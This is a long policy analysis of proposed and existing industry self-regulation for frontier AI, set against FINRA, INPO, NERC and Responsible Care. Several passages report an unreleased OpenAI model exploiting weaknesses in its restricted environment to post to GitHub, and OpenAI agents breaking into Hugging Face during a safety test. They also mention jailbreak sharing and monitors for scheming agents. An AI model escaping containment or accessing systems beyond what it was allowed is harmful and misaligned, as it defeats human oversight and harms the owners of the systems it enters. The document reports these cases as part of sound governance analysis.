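Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that pay for it over the investors it is supposed to protect. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports this criticism and another from Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars from time to time than to comply.

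FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not apply the label to any in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases to identify at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but anyone can check its sources.

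Another criticism is that brokers can escape FINRA's supervision by becoming investment advisers, whom the SEC and the states regulate directly. A critic whom PIABA quotes says FINRA wants to relax its rules on brokers' outside work because too many brokers are leaving to become advisers, believing that advisers face less supervision. Compulsory membership binds only those who fit the definition, so if a similar body for AI covered only models above some size, developers would have a reason to keep their models just below it.

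### How much power Congress can give a private body

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Congress rewrote the law so that producers' boards could propose coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in 1940. Under what lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help an agency regulate, but the agency must make the final decision.

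Judges disagree about how much control the agency must have over the private body. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against the national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not rewrite the authority's rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. The same court later objected to the authority's enforcement powers, other courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration in 2025. If an agency must be able to edit a private body's rules, NERC's arrangement could also be open to challenge.

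Acting quickly is a harder problem. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI industry body that found an urgent danger in a model might likewise be unable to force the model off the market by itself, in which case someone at the supervising agency would have to be ready to act that day.

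The law professor Kevin Frazier takes the case for delegating AI oversight seriously, because the government has little expertise and moves slowly. But in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he warns that supporters may underestimate both the constitutional barriers and the past failures of audited self-regulation.

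### Four plans for an AI body

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a recent graduate of Harvard Law School, proposed in Lawfare an industry body for AI supervised by a government agency. The idea became more attractive to the labs in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily disable its two most powerful models. OpenAI then changed a release at the government's request, and neither company had a settled procedure to follow.

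On 25 June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body along the lines of FINRA. Days later Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it (republished in Claims Journal, 2026). Many of the plan's details were undecided. Thomas's detailed design followed on 30 July.

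| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, until a capability test replaces this | Developers of frontier models, with the same figure as a possible start | Labs whose models pass a threshold on regularly updated benchmarks | Not reported |
| **Board** | Independent majority of two or three seats | Independent and industry directors, proportions open | Independent majority, with open-source representatives | Not reported |
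| **Funding** | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| **Supervisor** | New agency built from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, agency open | SEC |
| **Enforcement** | Compulsory tests and audits, with suspensions and large fines left to the agency | Annual audits of procedure, later of results | Voluntary review, then a required pass before US release | Unclear |
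| **Foreign and open models** | Cloud and other providers may offer only approved ones | Mutual recognition with other countries | Same tests for all frontier models | Not reported |

The number of operations used to train a model is easy to count but is a poor measure of what the model can do. Google and Thomas both treat the threshold of 10^26 operations as temporary, but Google would let the new body replace it, while Thomas would reserve that decision for the agency. Thomas's choice is safer because the body's existing members would gain by setting the threshold to suit themselves.

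In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks labs to share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is the maximum, a lab could submit a model two days before launch and still take part. Hassabis would make passing compulsory once the testing had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. The game makers faced such a deadline in 1994, but nothing in Hassabis's essay would penalise labs that prolonged the voluntary stage.

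Of the four plans, only Thomas's explains how the agency would keep pressure on the industry body. Thomas expects that the industry, if left alone, would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The agency could therefore require the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. It could also punish a developer directly if the body didn't.

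Who pays affects both independence and competition. Thomas would charge the suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. No developer would then pay a fee to the body that judged it, and a small lab would contribute roughly in proportion to its use. But Google is a large supplier of computing power as well as a developer, so the levy would not completely separate the body from the labs it tested.

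Industry members would elect their governors to the board, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry and the independent side. This should keep out people whom the labs cannot respect, but it also lets the labs block a critic. The agency could veto candidates. Only the board could remove its members, because Thomas no longer expects an agency to be independent now that the president can dismiss its leaders at will. But courts require the agency to control the private body, so Congress could not protect the board from political pressure simply by keeping the agency away from it.

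For models whose weights anyone can download, Thomas would have the agency keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. Companies could deploy only registered versions and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. Foreign developers that kept their models on their own servers would have to meet the body's rules before American cloud companies could offer those models, but they would have no vote. These requirements would cover most business use, as Thomas intends, but not a person who downloads a model and runs it at home.

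A government agency could do all of this without a private body. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the first day to block a model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Thomas concedes that Congress could give such an agency industry funding and fast procedures, but doubts that Congress would let it pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost.

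A compulsory body needs legislation. Thomas suggests that until it passes, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with an antitrust exemption, and federal agencies could buy only from labs that complied. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the labs began planning SAFA without a supervisor after their talks about a body with government participation stalled.

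The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the SEC already supervises, has also offered to set AI safety standards. Stock exchanges write rules for the companies they list, subject to the SEC's approval, so no new statute is necessary. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the proposal, dated 1 December, would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reports. But a lab that disliked the rules could list its shares on another exchange, so they would have little effect unless the larger exchanges adopted similar ones.

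### Whether AI labs can be examined like brokers

A broker who overtrades a customer's account leaves a record of every order, and FINRA can compare that record with the customer's stated aims and with decades of earlier cases. Even the Nasdaq dealers, whom their regulator had barely examined, left evidence in their published prices. By contrast, a dangerous ability in an AI model may leave no trace until someone uses it, and testers who fail to find it cannot be sure it is absent.

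Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on the situations most likely to cause trouble, but they have to guess which those are.

Kahn describes a case at OpenAI in which the existing tests missed a problem. The company was using an unreleased model internally, in a restricted environment without general internet access. Over about an hour, the model found and exploited weaknesses in the restrictions to post a result on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent this. Thomas's plan would also cover models that a lab uses only internally.

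Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that no settled science exists for assessing frontier models. Models soon score near the maximum on existing benchmarks, reported results often omit uncertainty, and a model can change after it passes an evaluation. They therefore want a new body to certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and to call its early findings provisional.

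Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check whether each lab had followed its own published safety framework. This is sensible given the state of measurement, but it risks repeating the failure of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose auditors also checked procedures. A lab with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The audit reports would also be confidential, so outsiders could not compare the labs' frameworks and records.

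Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the AI industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, that the labs pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest institutions run the tests. The labs would have to promise funding and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad result. Unlike FINRA, which can demand a broker's records, AI testers generally see only what a lab agrees to show them.

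Secrecy would be a bigger problem than it is at FINRA. A finding that a model can break into a power grid would help an attacker, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving the details to the lab and classifying the most dangerous findings. The public would learn more than it does from INPO, but outsiders would still have to trust the ratings.

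NERC is in some ways a closer model for an AI body than FINRA, because it tries to prevent rare disasters that would harm people far from the company at fault. But engineers understand how power lines fail well enough to specify how far to keep trees from them, and AI failures are less well understood. Hassabis also wants AI tests updated perhaps every quarter, while the SEC was still dealing with FINRA's underwriting proposal three months after FINRA filed it. An AI body would probably need permission to change individual tests without a new rule each time, which would give the agency less control over the tests, the most important part of the system.

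The agency also has to understand what it is approving. The SEC has supervised brokers for decades and employs people who understand brokerage, but Thomas thinks it lacks the expertise to judge cyber and biological tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more of that expertise, though its director resigned in July after about three months. The government's shortage of experts is the main reason to give the work to a private body, but it would also make it hard for the government to notice if that body did the work badly.

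## The Frontier Model Forum measured against the earlier bodies

Supervised bodies for AI exist only as proposals, but the frontier labs have had an unsupervised one since 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July that year. Five days earlier, they had joined Amazon, Meta and Inflection in making eight voluntary commitments at the White House.

The Forum was partly a way of keeping one of those promises. In the second commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for adopting shared safety standards. They also promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard unreleased weights against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish each model's capabilities and limits. They intended to keep these promises until regulations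 covered substantially the same issues, and the administration said it would pursue legislation.

The commitments lacked some basic parts of a working code. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) noted that they did not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that no one was responsible for monitoring whether companies kept their promises.

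### Members, governance and money

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed the same six in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list did not include Inflection, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a lab several months behind the leaders could qualify for membership.

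According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for dealing with them. They must also show that they review the safety of their models, that a review could delay or suspend a release, and that they support outside evaluations. They also promise to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

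In the founding announcement, Anthropic (2023) and the other founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each member company, most of whom lead policy or public affairs. It does not mention an advisory board. By comparison, most of the Internet Watch Foundation's trustees come from outside the industry.

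When the Forum began, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, raised the possibility that it would become a lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that the testimony would not advocate particular policies. But in the same testimony, Meserole advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, which is at least close to a policy recommendation.

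Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure works out to about $500,000 per member if the six paid equally. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, had a budget of $99 million around 2010, or about $3.8 million for each of its 26 utilities. The Forum could not afford to send teams of twenty people into its members' offices for weeks at a time, even if the members agreed.

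### What the Forum does

In March 2025, 20 months after the Forum began, all its members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three subjects:

- flaws in models, including "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards
- attempts by outsiders to steal or manipulate models
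- new abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon

Sharing is voluntary and was at first open only to members. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures and no example of a lab warning the others about a dangerous new ability.

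The omission may reflect the members' incentives. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so all of them gain from hearing about it, and the company that reports it gives away little of commercial value. A lab that reports a new ability, however, shows its competitors how far its research has progressed. Antitrust law may also make companies cautious, since Meserole asked for clearer guidance on which security information they may legally share.

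The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors also set up a fund for safety research in October 2023, with more than $10 million. Its first two rounds of grants gave about $9.2 million to 23 recipients. One project, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. AI companies and regulators can use it. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

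By July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. The reports explain how a company might set danger thresholds, test a model against them, add safeguards and use outside assessors. Late in 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It combines four scores: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

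### Rules, inspections and penalties

The Forum's membership criteria are its closest equivalent to rules. Like the codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, they require a company to have a process for reviewing safety but do not define an unsafe result. A lab could meet them with a review process that had never delayed a release. The Forum's technical reports are more specific, but members are not required to follow them.

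Nothing in the criteria, the annual report or the Forum's account of its governance provides for inspecting, ranking or expelling members after they join. The jailbreak scale could be used to compare companies if somebody published the number and severity of successful jailbreaks on each company's models. For now, the Forum presents it as a way to decide which flaws to fix first.

The Forum does control the information its members get from one another, which they want. It could in principle cut off a careless lab, but this would be a poor punishment because the lab would then be slower to fix its models, and the public would bear some of the risk. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies outside the Forum. That would probably make AI safer, but a company would also lose less by not joining.

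Outsiders can see little of what the members do. In a March 2025 brief, the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model failed such a test could help a terrorist. But the public then has to rely on each company to sort the results.

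The best outside evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on 30 points taken from the White House commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero meant the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company might have had good security without disclosing it.

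The Forum's members disclosed more than other signatories, which looks better than the record of Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than similar companies outside it. But the study doesn't show that the Forum caused the difference. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and its members include some of the richest companies in the world. Membership probably also added a point or two to their scores, because the scoring gave credit for joining a body for sharing information.

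The table compares the Forum with three earlier bodies. It leaves out the threat of legislation.

| | Frontier Model Forum | INPO | Game rating board | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules for members** | Conditions for joining, otherwise advice | Standards above the legal minimum | Ratings before sale, limits on advertising | More than 100 management practices |
| **Inspection** | None announced | Team visits about every two years | Review of game footage, undercover shoppers | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 |
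| **Ranking or discipline** | None announced | Grades that all the chief executives hear | Fines and new ratings | Expulsion possible but unused in its first decade |
| **What a defector could lose** | Shared threat information | Insurance | Shelf space and access to consoles | Membership |
| **Whether outsiders can see breaches** | Rarely | Rarely, though federal inspectors read the evaluations | Yes, in shops | Only by analysing federal pollution data |
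| **Shared fate** | Partial | Strong | Moderate | Strong after Bhopal |
| **Regulator behind it** | None that licenses models in the United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal Trade Commission, which tested shops but could not enforce ratings | Environmental Protection Agency, which did not enforce the code |

The Forum is weaker than INPO and the game rating board on every measure in the table. It most resembles the early Responsible Care program, although that program at least required members to report on their own progress every year.

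### The defence that the Forum is not a regulator

The Forum's supporters can answer that this comparison is unfair. Its stated mandates are to identify good practice, advance research and help companies share information, and nobody criticises a scientific society for failing to fine its members. They can argue that the Forum should be grouped with technical standards organisations because it publishes advice and enforces nothing.

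Keeping the two jobs apart also has a practical benefit, because a lab may be less willing to report an embarrassing flaw to a body that could punish it. INPO did both jobs, but it could rely on secrecy, an insurer and a federal regulator in ways the Forum cannot. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belonged to the Forum but were planning SAFA in 2026, which suggests that they too saw setting and testing standards as work for a different body.

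The defence that the Forum is not a regulator describes it accurately, but it also means that the Forum's existence gives lawmakers no reason to postpone regulation. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that it would be easy to treat the Forum as such a reason. The White House also expected more than an exchange of knowledge in 2023, since the companies promised to "adopt" shared standards as well as develop them.

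*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that voluntary initiatives like the Forum can have an important function in governing frontier AI because they use the labs' own expertise and resources. Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry consortia to have been key to improving safety. They do not assume that the lessons transfer automatically to AI, and they use incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to qualify them. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

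Aviation and nuclear power both have government regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a reactor, so their voluntary bodies are better evidence that such a body can add to a regulator's work than that it can replace a regulator. Consortia also succeeded in both industries, so these cases can show how a voluntary body might help but not how often one does.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

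No gatekeeper enforces the Forum's advice, but several kinds of company, and the government itself, control something that AI labs need.

Cloud providers have the most obvious power over AI labs, because frontier models need huge numbers of specialised computers and most labs rent at least some of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the largest cloud companies, all belong to the Forum, much as Hollywood's big studios owned the best cinemas. But a studio needed its competitors' cinemas to reach the whole country, while Google can train its models in its own data centres. The cloud companies could therefore discipline a small lab much more easily than one another. They would also lose a large customer by refusing service, and all three have invested in labs that rent from them. If they agreed to refuse a lab together, they would face the antitrust rule against boycotts.

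Chip makers have less leverage over labs. Nvidia could refuse a careless lab's next order, but the chips it had already delivered would keep working, and it would have trouble finding out what a buyer did with them. A lab could also rent Nvidia's chips from someone else or use chips designed by another company.

Insurers have less influence over AI labs than over nuclear utilities, because a lab can release a model without comparable insurance and no body gives labs grades that insurers could use. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability after an accident.

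Another problem, which the blogger aashishreddy describes in the early nuclear industry, is that once the possible damages from an accident exceed everything a company owns, extra spending on safety may not reduce the company's own expected loss. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion could cause an accident that did $400 billion of damage. A precaution that halved the damage would spare the public $200 billion but save the lab's owners nothing, because they would lose the whole company either way. An insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would also save nothing, though both would still want to make an accident less likely.

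Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, could insist on an independent safety assessment before buying a model, but they would probably ask most about failures that could hurt them, such as leaked records or wrong answers. A bank has little reason to pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger design a virus. Customers do sometimes care about such dangers, as when drug companies pressed DNA suppliers to screen orders, but the drug industry has unusual reasons to worry about biological weapons.

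Government buyers have a duty to the wider public. Mitch and colleagues outline a scheme where an outside assessor would check a developer's security before federal agencies could buy from it, and the government could later withdraw its approval. The White House budget office could set this up through purchasing rules, without a new law. Britain used a similar method to get internet providers to block the web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list.

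Mitch and colleagues rate the likelihood of compliance as medium for a federal purchasing scheme, medium-low for an industry certificate and low for self-regulation without a certificate. These are expert judgements, but they fit the historical cases, in which firms complied most when they had something to lose. The purchasing scheme would not affect a lab that sold nothing to the federal government, and very strict conditions might drive developers away. An agency that wanted the most capable model might also be reluctant to refuse it. Even so, government purchasing looks like the most practical place to start, because it does not require competitors to agree or any one company to turn away profitable business.

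### Whether the labs share a fate

A disaster caused by one lab's model would probably lead to stricter rules for all labs, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear utilities. Many people would blame AI in general, just as most Americans in the 1980s did not distinguish between chemical companies. The labs' models also share some technical weaknesses, which is why the labs tell each other about jailbreaks.

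Unlike most utilities in 1979, AI labs compete directly for customers. If a customer abandons one lab after a scandal, a competitor may gain the business. A lab that delays a model for extra testing may lose sales to one that does not. Competition also makes labs more secretive. INPO could send one company's engineers to inspect another's plant, but a lab would hesitate to let a competitor's researchers examine an unreleased model.

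The members also differ in how much they have to lose. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have other large businesses that would survive a long halt to frontier AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI. And the government can act against one lab at a time, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

The most important difference from the nuclear industry may be that some AI companies don't belong to the Forum. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so its members could reduce the risk of an accident at any American plant. The Forum's members cannot do the same for AI. Meserole described how outsiders can train a model on a more powerful model's answers, copying many of its abilities but not its safeguards. If they publish the new model, anyone can misuse it.

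This weakens the members' incentive to spend money on preventing a disaster. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a disaster, and that it would lead to a law that cost the members 100 million. If only the members' own models could cause the disaster, they would pay up to 40 million to remove the risk. If half of the risk came from other companies' models, the members could only lower the chance to 20%, so they would pay at most 20 million.

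## How credible the threat of law is for AI labs, and what they have offered

In the autumn of 2026 the frontier labs offered more than the Forum's exchange of advice. Three of them planned a standards body, six companies made promises at the White House, and several helped draw up a list of principles with the British king. Duball traces the new concern about safety to an accident at OpenAI in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. During a safety test, a group of the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The New York Times reported that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security.

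### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Zuckerberg had reportedly also advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

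The result was the plan for SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the labs hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December. Under the plan, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
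- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

Certifying auditors and setting rules for incident reports would go well beyond what the Forum does. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members thought it had too few resources for the job.

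The people the group considered for its top posts suggest that it wanted support from both parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had run President Biden's science office; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group had not yet approached some of them.

Meta and many developers of downloadable models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. SAFA would then start without Meta, one of the largest American developers, whose chief executive opposed the federal version. SAFA's standards could still cover these developers later if their models crossed a threshold. SAFA itself would set that threshold, which worries Cohere. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined, and nobody has explained what would happen to a member that failed a test or hid an incident.

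One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that a new body might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

### The promises made at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company promised four things:

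1. It will run "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. It will give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work and to see that problems get fixed.
3. It will have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
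4. It will put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The signatories overlap only partly with earlier groups. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the White House commitments of 2023 and belong to the Forum, did not sign. Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed, though neither belongs to the Forum.

The third promise is the most important because it brings in an outside auditor, but the auditor checks controls the company designed itself. Suppose a lab's control is to test each model once for its ability to help with biological weapons. If the lab runs that test, the control is operating as intended, even if a single test is far too little. The auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same limitation.

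Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

The administration has since added some pressure. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work that month by telling the labs to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

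On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The labs will therefore choose their auditors before the controls they are supposed to check are due, and probably before SAFA can certify anyone. All six companies accepted the dates (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

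LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole accord as "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" fits better, since nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Still, the deadlines improve on the 2023 promises, because by February anyone will be able to ask whether a company has an auditor and a board committee.

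The FTC might be able to give the labs' promises some legal force. It can already act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A lab that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk, though one that hired a lenient auditor probably would not.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, arranged confidential talks afterwards. On 4 December the foundation published ten principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists them all, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable".

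Each principle comes with practical implications, some of which are more specific. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI helps make the most consequential decisions about their health, education or legal rights. But the principles carry no penalties, and no body checks whether companies follow them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

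It is unclear how firmly the companies have committed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while the foundation says people from these companies participated and contributed. OpenAI's George Osborne said only that "we welcome" the principles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed them, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens.

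By the standards of the older industries, this is a statement of values rather than a code. It may help critics shame a company that later ignores it, but since nobody has defined prudence, it will be hard to show that a lab has been imprudent.

### How likely a federal law is

A credible threat needs a drafted bill, a majority behind it, an agency able to enforce it and a deadline.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, but the labs can use them to estimate what compliance would cost.

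Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, and LaCasse expects new debates on AI safety. Lawfare cites a figure of 80% of American adults who favour AI safety rules even if they slow progress. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, although Reuters had reported earlier that month that he did not mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the country far behind China. A weak federal law therefore looks possible in the next two years, but a strong one would need Trump to change his mind or many Republicans to vote for it.

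The main weakness of the legislative threat to AI labs is that it has no deadline like the one video-game makers faced in 1994. If a lab misses the task force's dates, no bill moves forward and no agency gains new powers.

Relying on CAISI for enforcement could also weaken the threat of law. The labs might doubt that the agency had enough staff and computing power to enforce a demanding law, and so expect such a law to burden them less.

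Bargaining models predict that companies will concede little when the threat of legislation is weak, and the AI labs' modest offers roughly fit that prediction. The labs have agreed to appoint auditors and committees, which is a smaller sacrifice than delaying an AI model. But nobody knows how likely a law is, and a serious accident could change the odds within days.

### State laws, lawsuits and powers the government already has

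The states have already carried out part of their threat to legislate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It does not let California stop a release, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. But most of the leading American labs are based in California, and its legislature can still pass a stricter law.

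OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that Congress would turn recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into a federal law and then bar the states from passing their own. This would spare the labs from following different rules in different states. It would also block the legislatures most likely to act while Washington is divided. If the federal law were no stricter than the state laws it replaced, the labs would face a weaker threat of legislation than they do now.

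Labs also face lawsuits. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports that they accuse the company of violating a computer-fraud law and argue that the agents acting on their own is no excuse. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits can make a careless lab pay damages even if Congress passes no new law, but only after someone has been harmed.

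Federal officials can act without a new law. An executive order in June 2026 invited labs to give national security agencies up to 30 days' early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order gave the government no power to block a release. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models. Such a power frightens a company more than a bill stuck in committee, but it gives labs little guidance on how to behave because nobody can predict when officials will use it.

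### Labs that ask for a law

Several AI labs have publicly asked for government involvement, which film studios and cigarette companies wanted to avoid. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. The table summarises its findings.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block dangerous ones | Assessors chosen in ways that protect their independence, such as random assignment |
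| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI, with no stated view on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded, government-supervised body | Annual audits, at first of whether the company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator that licenses models and data centres used for training | Testing as part of licensing |
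| Meta | No review before release, but government access to partly trained models | Not mentioned |

Zuckerberg rejects a review because, he says, the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". He nevertheless signed the Joint Commitment, which requires an outside auditor. The two positions are consistent if the auditor never delays a release, and nothing in the four promises gives an auditor the power to do so.

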